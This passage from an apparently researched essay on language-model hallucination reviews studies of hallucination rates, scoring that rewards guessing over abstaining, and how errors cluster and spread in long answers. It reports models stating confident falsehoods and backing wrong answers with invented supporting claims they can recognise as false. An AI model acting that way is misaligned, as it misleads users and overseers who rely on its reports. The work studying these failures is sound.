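|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Accuracy has risen a lot since GPT-5, but the hallucination rate has not fallen at the same pace. Claude Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7 but gives about as many wrong answers. It lacks fewer facts, but it makes false statements about a larger share of the facts it lacks. For a subject like Varnholt, where a model lacks almost all the facts, the hallucination rate is a better guide than accuracy.

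These questions are hard, but the facts they test are not necessarily rare in the training data. Jackson and colleagues picked questions that only an expert should be able to answer and checked that the set was difficult for leading models. The results therefore show what models do when they lack the answer, but not how often they lack it for obscure subjects in ordinary use.

*It's All Training* (2026) comes closer to comparing subjects by whether they appear in the training data. It describes BAGUETTOTRON-MoE, a model trained entirely on synthetic text that its developers generated from a set of Wikipedia articles. They tested the model on 500 subjects from that set and 600 subjects outside it, matched for page views. The model abstained on 20% of the subjects in the set and 67% of those outside it. Another language model, OLMoE, abstained on only 7% of the outside subjects. Both models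 were tested on the same 600 subjects, so obscurity can't explain the difference between them. But both abstained less often on outside subjects whose titles appeared somewhere in the synthetic text, with BAGUETTOTRON-MoE abstaining on 59% of these and OLMoE on 2%. A model may be more likely to answer when a name appears even a few times in its training data, which would raise the risk of a false answer about someone like Varnholt, whose name appears in two or three documents.

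Abstaining doesn't always keep falsehoods out of the text either. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. It examined 64 replies in which models abstained and found that 23 still made specific factual claims about related concepts. A model could decline to describe Varnholt and still invent a fact about her town's land registry.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

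Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model's best guess for Varnholt's birth year is 1911, to which it gives a 5% chance. Answering "1911" earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that under such marking, abstaining is never the best choice, however doubtful the answer. It examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

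Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and they can use the same grading as a reward during reinforcement learning. The model then produces many answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Answers that name a year sometimes earn a reward, while "I don't know" never does, so the model learns to name years more often. A vague answer such as "early in the twentieth century" may be true of Varnholt, but a grader looking for "1913" will probably reject it. Training can therefore teach a model to answer precisely and confidently when it doesn't know the fact.

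Marking can reverse the incentive to guess. If the instructions set a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, a guess raises the expected score only when its probability of being right exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, and the guess "1911" would score −8.5 points on average. The Omniscience Index deducts one point, equivalent to a threshold of 50%. A model that maximised its score on this index would still be wrong almost half the time on its least certain answers.

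*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues from proofs and a survey of tests, not from experiments that train models under different marking schemes. The same four authors continued the argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Some independent evidence is consistent with their argument. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests how often models abstain when they should. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model trained further on the output of a thinking model, had the highest average accuracy, at 81%, but abstained in only 46% of the cases that called for it. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had an accuracy of 78% and abstained in 66% of those cases. But OpenAI's thinking model o1 also abstained in 66% of them, with an accuracy of 80%, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it guess.

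Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found that language models can have internal signals that distinguish known from unknown entities and influence whether the model refuses to answer. Hallucination rates also differ widely between models of similar strength, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over guessing.

Saying "I don't know" about a person's profession helps prevent drift because it leaves no false claim in the prefix for the next sentence to build on.

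### Errors about facts that models know

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, cites *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models also make false statements about facts they know, with high certainty. The high certainty rules out the simplest explanation, that the model drew an unlikely token by chance. A first error therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap in the training data, though the finding doesn't show that such errors are as common as errors about rare facts.

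Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that failures on known facts are common enough to matter. When it answered without thinking first, Gemini 3 Pro failed their recall test for 15% of the popular facts it had stored. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the order of the original article, but 74% when they reversed it. With multiple-choice answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models.

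Models can therefore recognise answers that they fail to produce, so when a model gets a stored fact wrong and defends the mistake with more false claims, those claims could count as hallucination snowballing. A study that uses only mistakes about stored facts will miss inventions like Varnholt's medal, which are the most dangerous errors according to the hypothesis.

Counts of errors about obscure people may also be too high. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that sources often give different accounts of the same rare fact, while most tests accept only one answer. A model that gives a less common but well-supported account is then marked wrong. This problem is probably too small to explain the gap between rare and popular facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, because they discarded questions for which a web search found more than one answer.

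### Whether errors spread further for obscure subjects

None of these measurements shows whether an error leads to more later errors in a biography of Varnholt than in one of Einstein. Most use separate questions, so one answer can't affect the next. FActScore and *CommonWhy* examine longer answers, but a higher share of false claims about obscure subjects could mean each claim is more likely to be wrong even without earlier errors.

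Answers about rarely mentioned facts also tend to have more text after the first error. Suppose again that 5% of claims are false on an easy subject and 40% on a hard one, and that no error affects another. On average, the first error comes at the 20th claim on the easy subject and between the second and third on the hard one. In biographies of 20 claims, more than a third of those on the easy subject contain no error, while nearly all of those on the hard subject continue for many claims after the first error. Even if each error had the same effect on later claims in both cases, self-conditioning could affect far more claims in answers about obscure people.

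Comparing models of different sizes gives a little indirect evidence on whether errors spread further when a model knows less. Chakrabarti compared the risk of an error after an error with the risk after a correct claim, and found that the ratio was higher in larger models, which know more. If thin knowledge made errors spread further, we might expect the opposite. But larger models also make fewer errors after a correct claim, which leaves more room for the ratio to rise, and a difference between models may not hold between subjects.

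A direct test would plant the same kind of error, such as a wrong profession, at the same point in biographies of famous and obscure people, then measure how many percentage points the share of false claims rises for each group. It would have to exclude claims that merely restate the planted error. It would also need reliable sources on the obscure people, since claims about them are the hardest to check.

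## Where errors fall in long answers

Researchers can look for drift by checking every claim in a finished answer and noting where the false ones fall, without changing anything the model writes. The share of claims that are true usually declines over the course of an answer, but the size and shape of the decline vary with the model and the task.

### Strong openings in biographies

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Annotators split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, was 58% overall, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, claims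 later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones.

Min and colleagues offered two explanations for the decline in accuracy later in a biography, but tested neither. Biographies tend to open with facts that the training data repeat often, such as nationality and profession, and early errors may cause more errors later. Zhao and colleagues cite *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whether models know claims to be true, for the same decline in later text.

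The annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant to the person. In the InstructGPT and ChatGPT biographies, nearly all such claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, if a biography wrongly puts an actor in a film, a sentence about the film's director is irrelevant. Irrelevant claims count as errors when precision is calculated, and they made up just under a quarter of all errors for both models. The content of these errors clearly depends on earlier ones. But if the model had not written about the wrong film, it might have made some other false claim instead, so the total number of errors would not necessarily have been lower.

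### The semantic drift score

The same fall in average accuracy could come from answers that switch abruptly from true claims to false ones or from answers that mix the two throughout. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) designed a score for how cleanly an answer separates into a correct part and an incorrect part. For every possible split, they average the share of claims before it that are right and the share after it that are wrong. The semantic drift score is the highest of these averages, and the split that produces it is the drift point.

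An answer might make eight claims in this order: right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. If we split it after the second claim, all the claims before the split are right, and four of the six after it are wrong. The average of 100% and 67% is 83%. No other split gives a higher average, so the score is 0.83. An answer with all its right claims before its wrong ones would score 1.

Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote biographies of 500 people, which had a mean score of 0.78. Spataru and colleagues expected about 0.5 from text without a clear separation between right and wrong claims, but this is too low because the score always uses the most favourable split. The biographies contained about 44 claims on average, 45% of them correct. If a biography has 20 right claims and 24 wrong ones, and the first claim is right, then splitting after that claim leaves 100% right before the split and 56%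 wrong after it. These average 0.78, so the biography scores at least that much even if the other 43 claims are in random order. Requiring at least three claims on each side of the split rules out this case, but three right claims at the start would have much the same effect.

A shuffle test gives better evidence that the order is real. Spataru and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels 1,000 times in each of the roughly 40% of biographies that scored at least 0.75. The average probability that a shuffled version scored as high as the original was below 0.02 according to the paper's main text, and below 0.02% according to an appendix. Either figure makes chance an unlikely explanation for the order in these biographies.

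Their other results suggest that the correct part is usually short. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% contained ten correct claims before the first false one. The scores formed a single cluster for very well-known people but began to split into a high group and a low group for lesser-known people. Spataru et al. suggest that with a lesser-known subject, the model either states a few correct facts and then drifts, or mixes true and false claims from the start.

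Two of their examples show different ways such declines can arise. A biography of Steve Cummins contains one correct claim, followed by an invented rugby league career with clubs in England and Australia. The model could have run out of knowledge after the first claim, with no error causing another. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand describes her as a former flight attendant and then, in separate sentences, as a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. The repeated sentence pattern probably made each further title more likely. But the series started from a true claim, so self-conditioning can produce false claims without an initial error.

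### Summaries of a text in the prompt

A model that summarises a document is given the facts, so running out of memorised ones would not explain errors late in a summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into fifths and scored each fifth for faithfulness, meaning how strongly the source text supports its claims. A second language model split the summaries into claims, and an entailment model compared each claim with the source.

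When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of Wikipedia articles about 8,000 tokens long, the five parts of the summaries scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, in order. Across eight article lengths, the last fifth scored an average of 0.084 below the mean of the first four. For Mistral 7B, the average drop was only 0.007, and the first fifth often scored lowest. Both models generate text one token at a time, so that alone doesn't make a late decline inevitable.

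Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones to see whether summaries just leave less important and less certain material until last. The human summaries became less faithful around the middle but recovered towards the end, while Llama's did not, so importance alone doesn't explain Llama's decline. Yang and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In Llama, the last sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, but in Mistral the three received similar amounts.

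Yang et al. take the difference as a sign that models make more errors when they rely more on their own text and less on the source. If so, Llama's late errors would be a form of self-conditioning, though not necessarily on earlier errors, since a model can rely too little on the source even when its summary so far is accurate. The evidence is weak because it comes from comparing two models that also differ in many other ways.

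### Length and correlation in GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used, at lengths of about 100 to 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 subjects that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages cover whole answers, but they allow a rough estimate of how accurate the added text is, assuming that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words and that the first 100 words of a longer biography are as accurate as a 100-word one. For a 200-word biography to average 92.2%, its second 100 words must have a precision of 89.9%. By the same reasoning, the next 300 words must have a precision of about 89.4%. Precision is therefore higher in the first 100 words than in the rest, but it hardly changes after that.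 If an error made every later claim more likely to be wrong, precision would fall more steeply as the text went on.

To see whether errors cluster, Zhao et al. turned each answer into a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for errors. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether values a given distance apart tend to be above or below the answer's average together:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1d_{1+k} + d_2d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

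Here $d_t$ is the value for claim $t$ minus the share of errors in the answer, $N$ is the number of claims and $k$ is the distance, or lag. In an answer with ten claims, two of them false, $r_1$ is 0.35 if the false claims are the fourth and fifth, and −0.28 if they are the third and seventh.

The formula subtracts each answer's own average, so differences in error rate between answers on hard and easy subjects can't by themselves create a correlation. This is the separate baseline that Heckman called for in employment data. The subtraction also biases $r_1$ slightly downward. If the claims are in random order, its expected value is $-1/N$, or −0.02 in an answer of 50 claims.

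For GPT-4o, the average autocorrelation was about 0.1 at a lag of one claim and close to zero at lags of two to eight. An error therefore weakly predicted an error in the next claim, but was almost no help in predicting errors in the seven claims after that.

Even the link between errors in neighbouring claims may come partly from how researchers count them. In an example from Spataru and colleagues, a biography calls *Ignorant Art*, a mixtape by the rapper Iggy Azalea, her debut album. Splitting the text into claims turns this mistake into three errors: that she has a debut album of that name, that *Ignorant Art* is a debut album, and that it is an album. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average in Min and colleagues' study, so most neighbouring claims come from the same sentence and may repeat parts of each other. To rule this out, researchers could leave out pairs from the same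 sentence or count each mistake only once.

### The risk of an error after an error

Chakrabarti reported much stronger clustering in a single-author preprint of July 2026. He used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and 401 prompts from LongFact++. Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the claims and checked them by web search. Chakrabarti then compared the error rate immediately after a correct claim with the rate immediately after an error.

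Pooling all answers combines easy subjects with hard ones, so he also analysed only the mixed answers, those with at least one supported and at least one unsupported claim. For Qwen3 8B, this restriction lowered the relative risk from 2.85 to 1.71. The table gives the results for mixed answers, with $a$ and $b$ as in the earlier two-state chain.

| Model | Errors after a correct claim ($a$) | Errors after an error ($b$) | Difference ($b-a$) | Relative risk |
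|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with every step up in size, but from 1.7B to 8B it rises because $a$ falls. The difference between the two error rates stays at about 20 errors per 100 next claims in all three models. Chakrabarti's conclusion that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models therefore depends on using the relative risk rather than the difference.

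Restricting the sample to mixed answers also removes only part of the confounding. In the earlier example of easy subjects (5% of claims false) and hard ones (40%), pooling alone gave a relative risk of 1.9. If each answer has 20 claims, the restriction removes about a third of the answers on easy subjects and almost none of those on hard subjects. The relative risk falls to 1.5, with an error rate of 24% after a correct claim and 36% after an error. Differences in difficulty could therefore still produce much of the gap that Chakrabarti found in mixed answers.

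The randomness of sampling doesn't seem to cause the clustering. Chakrabarti also tried greedy decoding on a subset of 32 prompts, and the relative risk stayed above 1 for all five models tested, from 1.43 for the smallest to 2.14 for Qwen3 4B. It was higher than with ordinary sampling for three of the four models he tested both ways.

Suppose nonetheless that the whole difference for Qwen3 8B is causal. With $a = 0.29$ and $b = 0.50$, the chain gives the following number of extra errors per error and long-run error rate:

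$$\frac{b-a}{1-(b-a)} = \frac{0.21}{0.79} \approx 0.27 \qquad x^* = \frac{a}{1-b+a} = \frac{0.29}{0.79} \approx 0.37$$

On average, every four errors would cause about one more. In the long run, 37% of claims would be false, compared with 29% if errors had no effect on later claims. This is a real loss of accuracy but far from a collapse. The error rate also nearly reaches its long-run level within three claims. If the first claim has a 29% chance of being false, the second has a 35% chance and the third a 36% chance.

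The speed of this rise matters because Chakrabarti also found that the error rate rises roughly steadily from the beginning of an answer to the end. An effect that passes only from one claim to the next can't produce such a steady rise. Either the effects of errors last much longer than the chain allows, or something else makes later claims harder, such as the model running out of facts.

The chain also lets us compare these results with GPT-4o's. The autocorrelation in a long answer generated by the chain is $b-a$ at a lag of one and $(b-a)^2$ at a lag of two. Zhao and colleagues found a lag-one value of 0.1 for GPT-4o, so $b-a$ would be 10 points, about half of Qwen3 8B's 21. This also implies an autocorrelation of only 0.01 at a lag of two, which fits their finding of almost no autocorrelation beyond the next claim. On these figures, each of GPT-4o's errors would cause 0.11 extra errors.

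GPT-4o would still have the higher relative risk. If 9.5% of its claims are false and $b-a$ is 0.1, the chain's error rate is 8.6% after a correct claim and 18.6% after an error, a relative risk of 2.2. Relative risk alone would suggest that errors spread more in GPT-4o than in Qwen3 8B, although each GPT-4o error causes fewer than half as many extra errors.

The two studies used different models and different baselines. Zhao and colleagues gave every answer its own baseline, whereas Chakrabarti pooled the mixed answers, so remaining differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap between 0.1 and 0.21.

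### Do larger models decline faster?

Chakrabarti also claims that accuracy declines faster in larger models over the course of an answer. He fitted a curve to the probability of an error at each relative position, with a separate baseline for every answer. He then reported the rise in the error rate from start to end as a percentage of the starting rate. By this measure, a rise from 10% to 20% is an increase of 100%, while a rise from 60% to 70% is an increase of only 17%.

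The table shows his results for LongFact++. Multiplying the starting rate by the relative rise gives the approximate rise in percentage points. The last column gives the change in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the error rate. Log-odds have no upper limit, so models that already make many errors have as much room to get worse on this scale as models that make few.

| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Rise in points | Change in log-odds |
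|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 9 | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 19 | 0.75 |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 23 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 20 | 0.98 |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 15 | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 17 | 1.14 |

The relative rise is 11 times as large for the 32B model as for the 0.6B model, but in percentage points the 32B model's rise is only about twice the 0.6B model's and is smaller than the 4B model's. The log-odds also show no clear trend among the four largest models, and the 95% intervals for the 4B model (0.90 to 1.10) and the 32B model (1.00 to 1.28) overlap. The 0.6B model declines less than all the others on all three measures, but from 4B upwards there is little evidence that size makes the decline worse.

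Chakrabarti's main result is that the decline grows by up to 39 times with scale. This figure compares the relative rise in error rate for Qwen3 1.7B (5.8%) and Qwen3 32B (229.6%) on biographies of people from Min and colleagues' set. But 90% of the 1.7B model's claims were already false at the start of an answer, so its error rate could have risen by at most 11%, even if every later claim had been false. Most of the 39-fold difference is therefore because the smaller model had little room to get worse.

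The biography results are also imprecise. The interval around 229.6% extends 79 points either way, and the one around the 14B model's 127% extends 60. The biographies covered only 64 people, and the average answer contained between four and nine claims. In OLMo, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, the relative rise was 63% in the 7B model and 25% in the 32B model, and the 25% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On a third set of prompts, based on subjects that real users had asked chatbots about, Qwen3's relative rise was 75% at 8B, 31% at 14B and 90% at 32B.

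This third set also gives some evidence about rare facts. Half of its 48 subjects had no Wikipedia page. Across 11 models from three families, the decline over an answer was statistically significant in ten models for subjects with a page, but in only six for subjects without one. If errors spread further when a model knows little, the decline should have been clearer for subjects without a page. However, answers about obscure subjects contain more errors from the start, so they have less room to get worse, and 24 subjects in each group are too few to settle the question.

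All these figures depend on Claude's judgements, which no human checked. Chakrabarti says that the early positions are the most sensitive to checking errors, but checking errors late in an answer could matter too. Biographies tend to leave obscure details for later, and a search is less likely to find a source for such a detail even when it is true. A checker that counts unsupported claims as false may therefore exaggerate the decline. Zhao and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness.

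### Error chains in research agents

Systems that search the web and write reports produce a long record of plans, searches and summaries before they answer. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (January 2026) traces errors through these records by linking false claims to later claims by entailment, and to later actions, such as searches, that build on them. Only the records from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Deep Research and an open-source system from Salesforce were detailed enough for this analysis.

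In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the source errors, the ones that led to others, occurred in the first third of the record. The paper describes this as a cascade from early mistakes. But source errors tend to come early for a simple reason: an error near the beginning has more text after it in which a linked error can appear. Suppose that errors are spread evenly over the record and that any two are equally likely to be linked. The earlier of two linked errors then falls in the first third with a probability of

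$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

The comparison is rough because the calculation counts pairs of errors, while the paper counts source errors. Even so, a figure just above 57% gives little evidence that early errors are more harmful than later ones.

The Salesforce system, by contrast, had fewer early sources and made more than 40% of its errors in the last third. Replacing its language model, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-5 on 20 queries changed the share of late propagation only from 43.4% to 42.7%. Where errors fall may therefore depend more on how developers organise the agent's work than on the model.

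Actions based on an earlier false claim were also rare, making up between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions in the five systems for which the paper could measure them. The share might be even lower in ordinary use, because the researchers selected most of the queries for the many errors two other agents made on them, and altered the rest to have no answer. However, the percentages count every action equally, and a single bad action can ruin a report if it sends the agent after the wrong person or company.

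### Why counting errors cannot identify their cause

Late claims differ from early ones in subject matter as well as position. A biography usually begins with nationality, profession and date of birth, and covers minor posts, awards and family later. If a model is less accurate about awards than about nationality, its precision will fall towards the end even if every claim is independent of the others. To separate the effect of position from that of subject matter, a researcher would have to compare claims of the same kind at different points, such as awards at the start of some answers and at the end of others.

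Giving each answer its own baseline error rate still doesn't show whether early errors cause later ones. A difficult stretch within an answer makes errors cluster even if none of them causes another.

Repeated sampling comes closer to a fair comparison. Suppose a model continues "Ilse Varnholt was an Austrian" 100 times, and ten of the continuations begin with "land surveyor". All 100 had the same prefix up to that point, so only the random draw separates these ten from the others. If the ten go on to contain fewer errors, the choice of profession must be the cause. Greedy decoding, which Zhao and colleagues used, doesn't allow this comparison because it is designed to give the same continuation every time. With an obscure subject, the correct word may also be too unlikely to appear in 100 attempts. It is easier to write the correct word into the prefix and let the model continue from there.

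## Controlled experiments on factual text

Two experiments on how an error affects later text had seemingly contradictory results, but they tested different kinds of error. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that language models back up wrong answers with claims that they can recognise as false. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues put false statements into the first sentences of biographies and found that the rest of the text was no less accurate. Justifying a wrong answer to Zhang and colleagues' questions requires another false statement, whereas a wrong birthday has almost no consequences for the rest of a biography.

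### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first set, the question is whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always is. In the second, it is whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none did. In the third, it is whether any series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights between 14 cities, and none ever does. A model that answers wrongly can therefore support its answer only with a factorisation, a senator with the right background or a flight that doesn't exist.

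The questions also take several steps of reasoning, generally more than such a network can complete while computing one token. Yet the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 96% of GPT-4's, so the models usually committed to an answer before doing any reasoning.

For example, GPT-4 replied that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether 13 divides 9677 in a new session, without the wrong answer in the prefix, and it correctly said no. Across the three sets, they report that ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims in this way and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Llama 2 70B, which they added in 2024, recognised 94%.

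In one answer, GPT-4 wrote that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. It correctly stated that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, then falsely added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In a fresh session, it answered that Hale's alma mater was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania. But when GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth, it repeated the claim in a fresh session. Zhang and colleagues don't count repeated errors like this as snowballing, because the model may simply have learned something false.

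### Reasoning before answering

The table shows how often each model answered wrongly, first with the plain question and then with "Let's think step by step" added to it.

| Model and prompt | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 27.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4, plain | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
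| GPT-4, step by step | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 87.2% | 73.4% | 40.0% | 66.9% |

GPT-4 did much worse than chance on the plain question. Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that tends to say "no" about primes or "yes" about senators will be wrong most of the time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong. These error rates show how easily the questions provoke a wrong answer, but they are little guide to how often the model errs in ordinary use.

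For the two OpenAI models, most of the wrong answers evidently came from answering too soon. But step-by-step prompting prevents the first error, so it doesn't test what an error does once it is in the prefix. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it recognised the false claim behind it in 55 of 58 cases.

Errors can also spread within the reasoning itself. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E, when there were only two. It listed the two real ones and made up a third, to city C. In the next step, it chose the invented flight as the only promising route.

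Step-by-step prompting helped much less when each question combined three problems, such as three pairs of cities. GPT-4 was then wrong on 40% of the flight questions, 70% of the prime questions and 60% of the senator questions. If it had handled each problem as well as when it was asked separately, the rates would have been about 12%, 21% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues found that the models again committed to answers too early. The figure for primes may be slightly too high, because the paper's sample question includes 2171, which is not prime (13 × 167).

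Changing how the program picks tokens had little effect on the average error rate. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 lowered it by less than two points for both OpenAI models. Zhang and colleagues could test beam search only on Llama 2, keeping ten candidate texts at a time. Errors about primes fell from 50% to 35%, but errors about senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average stayed at 66.7%.

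The paper's latest results date from March 2024. Thinking models write out their reasoning before they answer, so these questions would probably no longer make them commit to an answer early. They could still make the kind of error that ChatGPT made about city E.

### Recognition in a fresh session

The fresh session shows that a model can make a false claim even though it has the information to reject it. It is weaker evidence that the earlier wrong answer caused the false claim, because the two sessions differ in more than the prefix. The model has to produce a factor in the first session but only has to judge one in the second, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often recognise an answer they can't produce, even when they have made no earlier error. The correct verdict on a false claim is also always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes.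 Including some true claims would have revealed such a bias.

A direct test would change the first word of the reply and let the model continue. A reply that begins with "No" doesn't need to name a senator who attended the college, so the false claim about Hale's law school would almost certainly disappear. In this case, the early error increases the total number of errors. But the answer usually ends soon after the false claim that supports the first error, so the experiment can't show whether errors accumulate.

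The study also isn't about rare facts. The prime questions require arithmetic, and the flight questions include all the necessary facts. The senator questions do depend on facts learned in training, but the interesting cases are the ones where the model can correctly state the senator's real college.

### A false first sentence

Zhao and colleagues tested how a planted error affects ordinary long answers. They had GPT-4o write biographies of people from Min and colleagues' set, kept only the first sentence of each, and made a false version of that sentence. GPT-4o then continued from both versions. One false version placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland.

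| Factual precision | True opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

Precision was slightly higher overall after the falsified opening, and the continuations were slightly shorter, averaging 58.6 claims instead of 60.4. That works out to about 5.2 errors per continuation after a falsified opening and 5.6 after a true one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the falsified opening changed what the model went on to include. For example, Trivisonno's second biography leaves out his date of birth, which the first got wrong.

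That biography also drops the planted error in its second sentence, which places his show on a Cleveland station. It ends by calling him a Cleveland radio personality.

However, the experiment planted few errors. Falsifying the first sentence lowered its precision by only 14 points, because most of its claims stayed true. That is about 0.6 extra errors per biography if GPT-4o's first sentences contained 4.4 claims, the average for ChatGPT's sentences in Min and colleagues' study.

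With so few planted errors, a short-lived effect would be hard to see. If GPT-4o's autocorrelation were entirely causal, an error would make the next claim about 10 points more likely to be false. If the extra errors were spread evenly over the first sentence, the first claim of the second sentence would be false 1.4 points more often, and the next claim 0.14 points more often. Averaged over the second sentence, precision would fall by about 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues found. But 183 second sentences contain only about 800 claims, so chance alone could shift the result by nearly three points either way, and the experiment can't distinguish a weak effect on the next sentence from no effect.

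It is much better evidence against a lasting effect. The text after the first sentence contains around 11,000 claims in each version. If every planted error had raised the risk for all later claims by 10 points, precision would have fallen by about six points. It rose by 0.4 points, which could be chance. So for errors like these, the model that gives every past error permanent weight is wrong, at least if each error adds 10 points of risk.

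### Longer prefixes and new topics

In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two sections about the same person. The first covered early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words, while the second was always 200 words on the person's career. They checked only the career section. Lengthening the first section did not measurably reduce the career section's precision, which went from 92.5% to 92.3% as the section on early life grew to around 400 words, and from 92.5% to 92.8% as the section on personal life grew to 450.

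This result also bears on self-conditioning, although Zhao and colleagues don't use it that way. A 400-word section on early life should contain at least four times as many false claims as a 100-word one, since it is four times as long and probably less accurate. The model wrote those errors itself, and they made no visible difference to the career section. That is evidence against the idea that any error in the prefix makes later text less reliable. It leaves open whether an error leads to further false claims that follow from it, because a wrong primary school implies little about someone's career.

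The third experiment tested facts exhaustion. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on the same person's career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each divided equally between the two topics, so the total number of words on each topic was the same. Covering both topics in each answer raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3%. Zhao and colleagues tried three pairs of topics and found gains of 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

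The two split answers can state the same facts, so this amounts to comparing 200 words on a topic with 400. If the first half of a 400-word section has the same precision as a 200-word section, 88.3%, the second half must have a precision of about 83.8%. For early life combined with personal life, the same calculation gives 85.4% for the first half and 79.6% for the second.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate facts exhaustion with two biographies of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge. The version of about 100 words gives his date of birth and his main posts, including Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010 to October 2011. The 200-word version adds that he completed a law degree, began to practise and earned the respect of his peers, which is the padding one would expect from a model with little left to state. But it also wrongly dates his appointment as Chief Justice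 to 2009. Facts exhaustion doesn't explain this error well, because the model stated the right year in the shorter version.

From the three experiments, Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main reason longer answers are less accurate. It is probably a large part of the reason, but changing the topic doesn't isolate its effect. If the first 200 words on someone's early life include an invented school, the next 200 can include invented teachers and prizes. The school matters much less if the model turns to the person's career instead. Self-conditioning by implication would also make answers split between two topics more accurate. Only the experiment with falsified sentences could rule it out, and many of the errors planted there may have had few implications.

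### People the model knows

Zhao and colleagues ran the full set of three experiments only on GPT-4o. On other models they measured only the autocorrelation, which was 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 for GPT-4o. A false opening might also affect a weaker model more.

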